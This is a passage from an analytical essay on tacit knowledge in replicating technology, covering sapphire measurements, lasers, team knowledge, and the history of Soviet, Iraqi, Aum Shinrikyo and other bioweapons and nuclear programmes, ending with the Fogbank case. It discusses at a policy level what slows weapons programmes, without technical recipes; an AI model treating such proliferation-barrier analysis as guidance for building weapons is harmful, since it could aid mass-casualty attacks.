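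To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and records how fast the vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks out through the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low. A falsely high reading is much harder to get by accident. The high Russian values were therefore credible in principle, but some Western physicists doubted them, and others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals.

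In 1998 physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but never got above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, and in June 1999, after another week of work with him, they measured more than 100 million. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford, on American sapphire and with no Russian present, so special Russian crystals could not explain the result.

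The Glasgow team could name much of what they had learned. They had hung the crystals on steel piano wire, but Checkhov used fine silk thread, which made the clamping less critical. He used a much shorter loop, so fewer set-ups were wasted. He also spent half as long pumping air out of the chamber, because a rough vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. The thread needed a little grease, so he drew it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The team found that only some people had suitable skin, and they recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used. Above all, they said, they learned patience. They had tended to accept a reading if it came out the same several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov kept making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it.

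Collins argues that trust kept the team going. A little arithmetic shows how it could. Suppose that a laboratory thinks a reported result is genuine with probability p, and that if it is, each attempt to reproduce it has a chance s of succeeding. After k failures, the laboratory should believe in the result with probability

p(1 − s)ᵏ / [p(1 − s)ᵏ + 1 − p]

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50% chance that a result is real and that, if it is, each attempt to reproduce it has a 5% chance of success. After 20 failures, its belief that the result is real should fall to 26%, and it might reasonably stop. If it had started at 95%, the same failures would leave its belief at 87%. The expected difficulty of the work also matters. A laboratory that starts at 50% but expects half its attempts to succeed if the result is real should be down to 3% after only five failures. Collins therefore suggests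 that scientists publish how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes them now.

Trust can also keep people working on a result that is false. Collins remarks that if the claim had been paranormal, people would have taken the story of the disappointing crystal almost as disproof. Checkhov's visits were also not the only way to succeed, since an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999. But his changes to the equipment and working routine are specific enough that the visits very probably saved the Glasgow team a lot of time.

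### The early cyclotrons

The cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles, spread from Berkeley in the 1930s in much the same way. Its inventor, E. O. Lawrence, and his group published many papers about it, but according to Dennis, physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, who was among the best experimental physicists of the decade, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he decided to build a cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington.

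Dennis says that only people who had already built a cyclotron could build one away from Berkeley. Tuve's example supports a weaker claim, because he hired the graduate to make sure of success, and nobody knows whether Tuve would have failed without him. Still, a physicist of Tuve's ability evidently thought the papers were not enough to rely on.

### Inferring tacit knowledge from failure

Researchers cannot observe tacit knowledge directly. Some infer it by watching experts make judgements the experts cannot fully explain, or by asking them how they do it. Others look for people who had the instructions and still failed to copy the result. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) combines both approaches, using weapons designers' recollections and the record of how the weapons spread from country to country.

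In interviews, experts are often wrong about how they do things, as the Air Force instructors showed, and they may overrate how indispensable they are. It is easier to verify that a copied machine doesn't work, but a copy can fail for many reasons besides a lack of skill.

Problems other than missing tacit knowledge can also slow or stop an attempt to copy a technology. A group may have the wrong parts or materials, as the Glasgow team did when it spent three weeks on a mediocre crystal. It may also run out of money or not care enough to continue. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working TEA laser, could not get it to work, and gave up. A group with more at stake might have kept going and found the fault. Steven Flank, a scholar of nuclear proliferation whom Dennis quotes, lists money, political authority, good laboratory materials and access to imports among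 the things nuclear programmes run short of. An analyst who attributes all of a programme's delays to missing tacit knowledge will overestimate how long the next programme would take if it had more money or better suppliers.

Sometimes the original result is wrong, and then even a skilled experimenter will not reproduce it. This is especially hard to detect when scientists disagree about what the right result is, because they normally judge an experimenter's competence by whether she got the right result. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, argue that scientists need tacit knowledge even to agree on whether a replication has succeeded.

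Success after a visit can also have several explanations. Checkhov brought skill to Glasgow, but he also supplied the silk thread and gave the team a reason to persist. The best evidence comes from cases where most other things stay the same or where only the person moves. The later measurement at Stanford is one, because the laboratory and the crystal were different and the experimenter had trained with Checkhov. The TEA laser study is also fairly good evidence. The parts were cheap, the laboratories already had similar equipment, and several failed before contact with a working laboratory and succeeded afterwards. National weapons programmes rarely allow such a comparison, because their budgets, suppliers, staff and political support may all change in the same few years.

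### What colleagues supply

People in a professional network can see what properly done work looks like. No one in Glasgow could say how much grease was right, but experimenters who had seen the faint band it left on several crystals could judge the amount by eye. After one disappointing run, one of them looked at the band and decided he had used slightly too little. Video can show some of this, but a learner watching alone still has to work out what is wrong with her own apparatus.

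Experienced colleagues can help her find the fault. Checkhov would look at the Glasgow apparatus and say which changes would improve the reading and which would make it worse, and the team's leader recalled that he was right. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory realised that another group's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people had thought unimportant. He said he could see this only because of his earlier experience. In the example of the five settings, such advice cuts the number of combinations from 243 to nine.

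People also learn through their networks whom to ask and whom to believe. In Collins's laser study, 11 of the 12 links through which laboratories learned the technique built on an earlier connection. A Scottish laboratory got its information from Americans who had taken their doctorates in the same group as one of its members, and another link began because someone had been best man at a colleague's wedding. The one group that wrote to strangers had a fragile relationship with them at first. Learners need such connections partly because confident advice can be wrong, as it was about the precision of the electrodes.

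Scientists in the same profession do not always help each other. The British universities competed with one another, and their scientists often answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not know what to ask left without the information he needed. Collins told some laboratories about others working on the same problem, but they still did not contact them. He estimated that cooperation over the electrodes could have saved one laboratory about six months and £2,000. Only the British defence laboratory helped freely, because it was far enough ahead to have little to fear from competitors, and even it became less accessible as enquiries increased. Teaching also burdened the inventors, one of whom said that invitations to speak had stopped his development work for a year.

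Outsiders may get no help at all when the work is secret. Gibson (2026) explains in *Transforming learning* that recruits to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, may have studied nuclear physics at university but can learn the specifics of the weapons only in a secure setting, after they receive a clearance. Part of what they lack on arrival is therefore explicit knowledge that the government keeps classified. Someone with a harmful purpose also cannot get a good diagnosis of what is going wrong in his work without describing it truthfully to a person who might report him. The risk of being reported is a weaker safeguard against the misuse of dual-use techniques, because he can learn them openly from people who teach them for ordinary work.

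## What teams know that no single member knows

Boeing's wartime plant could build bombers quickly with inexperienced workers because much of the skill lay in how managers had arranged the work and how people had learned to fit their jobs together. A government or a terrorist group can hire skilled people, but it then has to turn them into a team, which several biological weapons programmes had great trouble doing.

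### Who knows what

In a large restaurant, no cook makes the whole menu. One grills, another makes the desserts, and each gets more practice at a few dishes than a cook who made everything. Together they also bring four different dishes to a table hot at the same moment, which is nobody's speciality. They manage this because they know roughly how long the others take and have developed habits such as calling out when a pan is two minutes from ready. If the owner sold every recipe to a rival, the rival's cooks would still have to work out their own timing.

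A team's knowledge differs somewhat from what Collins meant by collective tacit knowledge, which a person can take with her, as a fluent speaker takes her English when she moves abroad. A grill cook who changes jobs loses most of the old kitchen's timing, because it depended on the people next to her.

Part of a group's knowledge is knowing who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner first analysed this in couples and called it transactive memory. One partner may remember the relatives' birthdays while the other keeps track of the bills, and each needs to remember only that the other knows. Knowing whom to ask saves more effort in larger groups. Suppose only one person in an organisation of 100 can answer a question. A colleague who doesn't know who that is will have to ask 50 people on average, instead of one. A staff directory can record some of this knowledge, but it seldom shows whose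 answers are reliable.

Liang (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, tested the idea in a laboratory experiment with Richard Moreland and Linda Argote. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone worked in same-sex groups of three to recall the procedure and build a radio. People who had trained in groups kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios.

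People who have trained together may also be friendlier or more motivated, so the researchers checked videotapes of the groups at work for three signs of transactive memory: whether members remembered different parts of the procedure, whether they worked together smoothly, and whether they trusted one another's knowledge of radios. They concluded that joint training helped mainly by developing transactive memory.

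The experimenters decided who trained with whom, so the benefit of training together is well established for this task. It is less certain that transactive memory explains the benefit, because the experimenters could not assign it to groups, and a group may look smooth and trusting because its work on the radio is going well. Lewis and Herndon (2011), reviewing the research since then, report that laboratory and field studies have consistently found better performance in groups with stronger transactive memory. The field studies have the same problem, since success may also make colleagues trust one another more.

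Groups can learn some of this without practising the particular job. Prichard and Ashleigh (2007), in *The effects of team-skills training on transactive memory and performance*, found that teams trained in general skills, such as setting goals and allocating roles, developed stronger transactive memory and performed better than untrained teams. Experience of teamwork elsewhere may therefore help a new team develop transactive memory sooner.

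A group's knowledge is hard to move, even when its members move with it. Argote and the management scholar Paul Ingram, quoted in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), describe an organisation's knowledge as embedded in networks that link its members, their tasks and their tools. When part of a network moves, it has to fit the networks at the new site. In their view, people are easier to move than the connections among them. A restaurant that hires away a rival's best cook, for example, may find that she lacks the colleagues she used to rely on.

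### Designers and engineers at Los Alamos

Everyone in the radio experiment learned the same procedure, and any of them could have built a radio alone. The staff of a weapons laboratory, by contrast, have trained for years in different professions. The sociologist Benjamin Sims, who studied weapons designers and engineers at Los Alamos, found that the two groups kept their separate skills. Working together also taught them how to work across the boundary between their professions, a skill Sims called transactional knowledge.

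An architect who has worked with structural engineers for 20 years still cannot calculate the load on a large beam. But she knows when to bring an engineer in, which of his objections are negotiable, and how to phrase a question so that he understands what she is asking. He has learned similar things about architects. Transactive memory would include only her knowledge that he is the person to ask about beams.

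On Sims's account, a new programme that recruits an excellent designer and an excellent engineer may still lack the transactional knowledge to combine their skills. How serious this gap is depends on how much of that knowledge carries over from other work. People who have built aircraft or power stations have already learned to deal with other professions, and Prichard and Ashleigh's results suggest that some of this ability is general. They would have to learn the rest again, because it concerns a particular product and particular colleagues.

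Someone may also have to make the groups work together. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, a reviewer in Eden and colleagues, thinks Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos during the Second World War, mattered more as a manager than as a scientist. He kept the bureaucracy small and got separate parts of the project to deal with one another. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole Manhattan Project, handled its relations with the politicians and officials it depended on. Even a project with such high priority had to compete for money and materials.

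### Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's thesis

*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) argues that a biological weapons programme can gather the information and experts it needs and still fail, because its results also depend on how it organises and manages the work and on how its scientists treat one another. In this account, many officials and analysts focused on the wrong obstacle. They concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make because most of the equipment and materials are dual-use, so governments cannot restrict them as they restrict the fuel for nuclear weapons.

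She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same title, which compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo. She and a colleague interviewed former staff of the two largest programmes, including technicians, managers and administrators as well as scientists.

The interviews suggested that even very good scientists needed years to learn weapons work. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s and staffed by leading virologists from a nearby university. They needed about five years to acquire the additional expertise, even with training from experienced people from another weapons institute. American veterans, who had started with nobody to learn from, told her that they had needed about two decades.

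The contrast fits what happened with the TEA laser and the sapphire measurements, where contact with people who had done the work saved a great deal of time. But it doesn't show how much time the Soviet trainers saved, because the Americans began about 30 years earlier, when biologists knew much less, and because the two decades are the veterans' own estimate of how long it took them to feel they knew enough.

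Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence on management mostly concerns what kept such people from using and sharing their knowledge. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and then expanded its programme in secret. Concealment was expensive, and in her account it also made the science worse. The authorities chose not to link facilities directly, in order to limit what any one person knew. Some directors ran innovative institutes, but their advances did not spread to the rest of the programme.

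Compartments make it much harder to find the right colleague. In the organisation of 100 people, suppose that security rules divide the staff into ten sections of ten and forbid them to discuss their work outside their own section. If only one colleague can answer a question, she will be in the asker's section only about one time in 11. Otherwise the asker is not allowed to ask her, even if everyone knows who she is. Real organisations usually have more than one person who could help, so the odds are better than this, but managers can make up for the loss only by passing questions between sections themselves, and they may not understand the questions well enough to do it.

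The Soviet hierarchy made honest communication risky as well. The KGB, the Communist Party and the trade unions, which served the state, had representatives in every facility and interfered in scientific matters. Staff focused on following the correct procedure, and some faked their results. A faked result can do more harm to a team than an admitted failure, because colleagues who believe it build their own work on it. When they find out, they stop trusting genuine results too.

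Programmes also lost knowledge when they replaced or moved their staff. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's campaign against genetics had deprived Soviet biology of many competent scientists. Iraq began with a reasonably strong group of professionals, but the regime soon replaced them with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Both superpowers had repeated failures and long delays when they transferred work between facilities and teams.

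Programmes without a dictator could also be badly organised. The American programme drew on leading universities, but it had no unified management and a generally low priority, and the government reorganised it several times. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view, projects stopped and started because the programme had no one like Groves to keep politicians committed. After almost three decades, the staff could carry out research, production and testing but had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. South Africa left its scientists free of political control, and the programme's director, Wouter Basson, used that freedom to enrich himself.

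Research on nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, observed that nuclear weapons projects had progressed more slowly and succeeded less often since the 1970s. He partly credited international efforts to stop them but thought dysfunctional management was the main cause. Agreement between scholars of two quite different technologies makes the general claim more believable, but the support is limited because some of the same states, including Iraq, appear in both literatures.

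### The Soviet site in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 raised the fear that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. Kathleen Vogel examined that risk in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* by studying a former production site in Kazakhstan. She concluded that developing a weapon of military use required tacit knowledge as well as money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. That knowledge came from the accumulated experience of the people who had done the work, and it was not readily available elsewhere.

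The Stepnogorsk site had taken over work from a military institute in Sverdlovsk, where the authorities cut back the work after an accidental release of anthrax killed people in the city in 1979. According to NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center*, they moved core specialists as well as equipment to Stepnogorsk between 1984 and 1987. Evidently they did not expect the new staff to manage with documents alone. Full production never took place, so nobody found out whether the site could have operated at the planned scale.

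The transfer also shows that the Soviet compartments were not completely separate. Stepnogorsk belonged to Biopreparat, the part of the programme under civilian cover, and Sverdlovsk belonged to the military. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* notes that the two systems answered to the same senior officials and shared some technologies and personnel. Secrecy slowed the exchange of knowledge, but the authorities could still order people to move when they thought it important enough.

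If much of the knowledge belonged to teams, a scientist who emigrated alone would have taken only part of it with him. That makes lone emigrants less worrying, but it creates a problem for the aid programmes that the United States and other countries set up to keep former weapons scientists employed. The easiest way to employ them is to fund civilian research at their old institutes, but working with their old colleagues preserves what they know as a team. Dispersing them would let that shared knowledge fade, but it might also leave some of them out of work and more willing to consider a foreign buyer's offer.

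A government choosing between these policies would need to know how quickly such knowledge fades, and Vogel did not think anyone could say. In *Bioweapons proliferation* (2006), she argued that existing ideas of tacit knowledge were too general to assess the threat from the Kazakh scientists or to design specific policies, and that officials needed new ways to measure the erosion of such knowledge.

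### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons but failed. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) described the group as the only one that had yet tried to acquire and use biological agents to kill on a large scale. Because it failed despite impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, he thought such an attack might be far more difficult than many people claimed.

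Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the researchers who interviewed leading members of Aum, some of them on death row, for the report described in CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). At the report's launch, he said that biological work required a "hands-on feel" from the laboratory, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum's members had scientific degrees, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley classes the people in its biological programme as novices, with a general education in the subject and no practical experience of the work they were attempting.

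She thinks poor management made matters worse. The leader, Shoko Asahara, and his circle set goals the scientists could not meet, gave posts to loyal followers and punished failure, so members falsely reported success. The group lost some of its practical knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for fear of discovery.

Poor management cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the same leaders ran the chemical programme, which did produce a weapon that killed people. The two programmes had different staff and tasks, and Danzig's view that the biologists lacked the right practical experience explains the contrast better. Management may still have mattered a great deal, since better leaders might have noticed the lack of experience and looked for people with it.

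### How far the cases support the thesis

Hymans also reviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book for Eden and colleagues. He praised it but complained that it never clearly defined success. She replied by pointing to a footnote in which she counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the US and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. The South African programme looks more successful when judged by its own aims. Its main task was to supply poisons for assassinations, and Hymans notes that government death squads used them extensively.

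The definition also affects how reassuring the thesis is. Hymans pointed out that the 1979 accident at Sverdlovsk happened years before the Soviet programme had what its own military considered a finished weapon, yet it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city centre. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the accident involved an agent still under development, and that an agent alone is not a weapon. She is right about the term, but people living near such a facility are in danger well before anyone would call the programme a success, so the obstacles that keep a programme from meeting an army's requirements may not prevent a disaster.

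The Soviet programme is the hardest case for the thesis. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes its structure as the opposite of what using knowledge efficiently requires. Yet its scientists developed several kinds of weapon. The sociologist Lynn Eden, who introduced the reviews, cites a newspaper report that they produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. Hymans and Montgomery wondered how such a badly run programme had achieved anything.

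Hymans suggested that the Soviet programme's size and fragmentation might have helped it by giving scientists places to work where Moscow could not see them, whereas those in Iraq's much smaller programme had nowhere to hide from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagreed, replying that the security service and the party were present in every Soviet facility, and that South Africa's scientists achieved little despite having complete freedom. She credited the Soviet achievements partly to the country's earlier research and partly to certain directors and politicians who overcame the system's defects.

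She also pointed to how little the Soviet Union got for its effort. It started 20 years before the United States, but by the 1960s their achievements were similar. In its last two decades it spent enormous sums on a new generation of weapons but did not produce them. The comparison is good evidence of waste, as her account of Soviet management would lead one to expect. But her explanation of the successes is harder to test. If bad management explains the failures and exceptional managers explain the successes, almost any result will fit, unless someone can judge the management without knowing how the work turned out.

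Five cases are too few to separate the possible causes. According to the reviewer Philip Egert, the book considers three factors inside a programme (its organisation, management style and social setting) and five outside it (the amount of foreign help, the programme's ability to absorb that help when it arrives, its political priority, its economic circumstances and its location). Even if each factor were simply good or bad, the eight could combine in 256 ways. Montgomery would have liked a table comparing the programmes on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought a table would oversimplify the complicated ways the factors interact. The interactions probably are that complicated, but if so, the five cases cannot show how much any one factor contributed.

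Other explanations fit some of the same facts. Egert mentions that the American programme may never have matched what the armed forces wanted, in which case they would not have welcomed its products even under better management. Iraq lacked expertise as well as sound management because the regime replaced professionals with loyalists.

Aum, the only terrorist group in the comparison, was unusual. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says its resources, organisation and stable surroundings made it more like a state. Groups at war or on the run would face further difficulties, and many would prefer methods they already know. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that there are few cases of biological terrorism to analyse, and that little information had been available about Aum's.

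Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn about the state programmes. Former staff are often the best source, but they are recalling events decades later, and a scientist whose project failed may prefer to blame management. Even intelligence agencies, with more resources than any scholar, misjudged several of these programmes while they were running.

Experts may also misjudge how hard their own work was. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea about a Russian weapons scientist who assured her that terrorists could easily do what he had done. When she asked him to go through the whole process, at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and of skills that no single person would have. He conceded that it was not so simple. Former American scientists responded in the same way. But an interviewer who asks for difficulties at every stage will tend to hear about them,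 and nobody seems to have asked as many experts to look for shortcuts.

The interviews and histories make a good case that these programmes wasted much of the expertise they had. This makes their failures partly less reassuring, because a failure due to management is weaker evidence that the task is hard. Montgomery made this point about the Soviet attempts at genetic engineering, arguing that the whole programme had so many problems that its disappointing results are a poor guide to what a better-run one could do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself opposed his suggestion that governments might let hostile states waste their money on such weapons. She replied that one programme may reach a goal that another cannot, and that leaving a programme undisturbed gives it the stability and continuity it needs to learn.

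## How nuclear weapons knowledge is copied and lost

In June 1945 the physicist and Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995, based on cases like this, that later programmes had to redo much of the work even when they had documents from an earlier one, and that weapons designers rely on judgement that takes years to form. If designers stopped working and nobody replaced them, people could in a sense lose the ability to make nuclear weapons.

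### Copying a bomb that worked

Physicists had expected even the first bomb to be easy to build once they had the material for it. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the job would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to do engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

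The Soviet team thought it safer to copy a bomb that had worked than to rely on their own design. But their leader, Yuli Khariton, later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, because his staff had to repeat the same calculations and experiments. According to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), which reprints the 1995 article, Khariton at first asked for 70 people and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number.

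Britain began its nuclear weapons programme with first-hand experience, because more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war. They had to leave their written records behind, and an American law of 1946 ended the collaboration. They wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". In 1944 British planners had expected reactors and weapons together to need fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The British also changed the design, partly for safety reasons, so their weapon was not an exact copy.

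MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the national programmes, and these are the six that had openly tested a nuclear explosive when they wrote:

| Programme | Work began | First test | Years | Personal contact with an earlier team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
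| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Unclear | Unclear |

Every later programme took longer than the first. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype bomb but broke the promise, and the Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came as "mute monks who would read but not speak".

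These durations are weaker evidence than they look. The American project had far more money and industry behind it than its successors. The Soviet Union was rebuilding after a devastating war, and other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff to the bomb project. All six countries had to produce their own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can say how long the design work would have taken without this task. A country could have saved much time by using documents and still have taken longer than the United States. The growth of the British staff and Khariton's account of repeated experiments are better evidence because they concern the work itself.

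Pakistan may be a better test. American officials said that China had given Pakistan the detailed design of a weapon that China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still took several years to master it. One official remarked that a cookbook design does not mean "you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China also supplied enough material for two bombs in 1982, but that this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. If so, a shortage of material cannot fully explain the delay, although the evidence comes from officials and journalists, not from anyone in the programme.

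Countries that bought equipment had similar trouble. Iraq bought much of what it needed from Western companies but had too few people who could use it. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have run it.

Moving from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge. The United States took seven years, but the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France was slower, at eight. A team that had already built an atomic bomb had skilled people and a working organisation, and it knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

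### The second American laboratory

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had on file and draw on the national stock of nuclear material, but few of them had designed a weapon before.

Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955 but didn't begin to win trust as a design organisation until 1956.

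Livermore and Los Alamos shared a government, a supply of material and a set of files, so no foreign programme offers as close a comparison. But Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its failures therefore show that the files did not equip newcomers to design something new, though newcomers might still have succeeded with an old design. The laboratories were also on bad terms, which made it harder for Livermore's staff to get help in person.

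Foreign programmes seem to have succeeded with their first tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their claim. A team without an experienced designer could evidently build a weapon that worked the first time if it spent years on experiments beforehand.

### What designers say they know

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories about unclassified matters. By then the laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs, called codes, that simulate a nuclear explosion. The largest had about a million lines. Designers still thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in a test came within 25% of it, and they used judgement to decide which parts of a code to believe.

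One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". Others said that a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Dennis also gives roughly ten years for turning an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Newcomers learned by working beside senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. One interviewee estimated that the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of 80 around 1976.

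Factories depended on designers too. Parts often picked up small nicks and scratches, and testing or discarding every damaged part would have cost too much, so the plants sent reports to designers at the laboratories, who decided whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 such requests a month for each type of weapon. MacKenzie quotes one account from inside the weapons programme: "Documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication."

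Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to emphasise the importance of their judgement. Their case was stronger if the country's weapons depended on people who had learned their trade through tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this seriously, but they found that the minority who favoured a ban also thought judgement was important, as did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes.

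A more serious difficulty is that these people had spent their careers on advanced weapons, which leave less margin for error than simpler designs. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had ten years' experience of designing nuclear weapons, and the project succeeded in three years. The ten-year figure is therefore a fair estimate of the time needed to replace a senior American designer, but a poor guide to how long a state would need to make its first bomb.

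### Could people uninvent the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the practical skill needed to make nuclear weapons can be lost, though what is in books is permanent. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, everyone with that skill would be dead. Their successors could still make the weapons, but they would have to go through something like the original invention again. Most experts assume instead that nuclear weapons are permanent. A group of prominent American scholars compared their discovery to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

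Modern archaeologists who make stone tools are in this position. They have relearned how to shape flint, but they have no Stone Age toolmaker to watch, so they cannot be sure they do it the same way.

Skill can also become scarce well before the people who have it die. When David Lilienthal took over the new US Atomic Energy Commission in January 1947, less than 18 months after Hiroshima, he found one usable bomb and few people who knew how to assemble another from the available parts. The wartime staff had scattered, but most were still alive and the government could ask them to come back, which would not be possible after two generations.

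MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a qualified sense. Anyone starting again would know that the weapons work, so they would be less likely to give up after early failures than people who suspected the task was impossible. Britain's test in 1952 helped convince the French that a country smaller than a superpower could build a bomb. Some of the necessary skills would also survive in ordinary industry, especially nuclear power. And a group content with a crude weapon might not need everything the big programmes had learned. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a small group could build one if it had the material, though he later co-authored an analysis that gave more weight to the skills such a group would lack.

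With these qualifications, uninventing nuclear weapons means making them slower to rebuild. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction. In a disarmed world with open borders and good intelligence agencies, a government might take so long to rebuild its weapons that others could notice. They added that disarmament would also require control over nuclear material and a change in what governments want. Ritchie (2023) develops this broader view in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, where he describes "unmaking" a whole weapons complex by dismantling its institutions and supplies, changing how people think about the weapons, and letting the tacit knowledge fade.

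### After testing stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that a test ban alone might cause some of the loss, even if governments kept their weapons. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992. Benjamin Sims, whose work at Los Alamos produced the idea of transactional knowledge, later replied that when testing ended, knowledge shifted into new practices rather than simply disappearing, as designers and engineers found other ways to satisfy themselves and one another that the weapons would work.

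The Los Angeles Times (1995) described an archive where scientists could compare ageing parts with the original designs and look up old test results, and a $40 billion government "stockpile stewardship" programme that would build large new experimental machines. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, found the remaining designers training a new generation on simulated tests. Some of their problems had become very small, such as whether a new glue in an old weapon might matter, but others had become harder because they had to interpret records from the 1950s and 1960s in the light of modern physics.

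Sims's reply is convincing about the laboratories, which kept their staff busy and learned things that the Cold War designers had not known. But it does not refute the original argument, which concerned what would happen if designers had no successors, because the United States made sure that they did. It is also hard to check whether the new generation's judgement is as good as the old one's. Designers used to find out within moments of a test if they had been wrong, but now they compare simulations with other evidence and may never get such a clear answer.

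### Fogbank

Design work continued after 1992, but some production lines had closed, and the one for Fogbank proved hard to restart. Fogbank is the code name of a material used in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. In the 2000s the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the warheads, began refurbishing them to last another 20 to 30 years and needed to make Fogbank again.

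The US National Nuclear Security Administration struggled to remake Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the agency had kept few records of how its staff made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. By its own assessment, the nuclear agency lacked the "knowledge, expertise, and facilities" to make more. It spent $69 million on the production problems and finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The delay also caused logistical problems for the Navy.

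In its audit, GAO mainly criticised the agency's management, although people often tell this story as one of forgotten skill. The agency knew Fogbank was one of the biggest risks in the programme. It planned to build a new plant early, to practise in a small existing plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and disputes over safety rules. The agency did not use the small plant as planned, and it developed a cheaper and simpler substitute only at a late stage. GAO thought the agency might have avoided the delay and extra cost by following its own plan.

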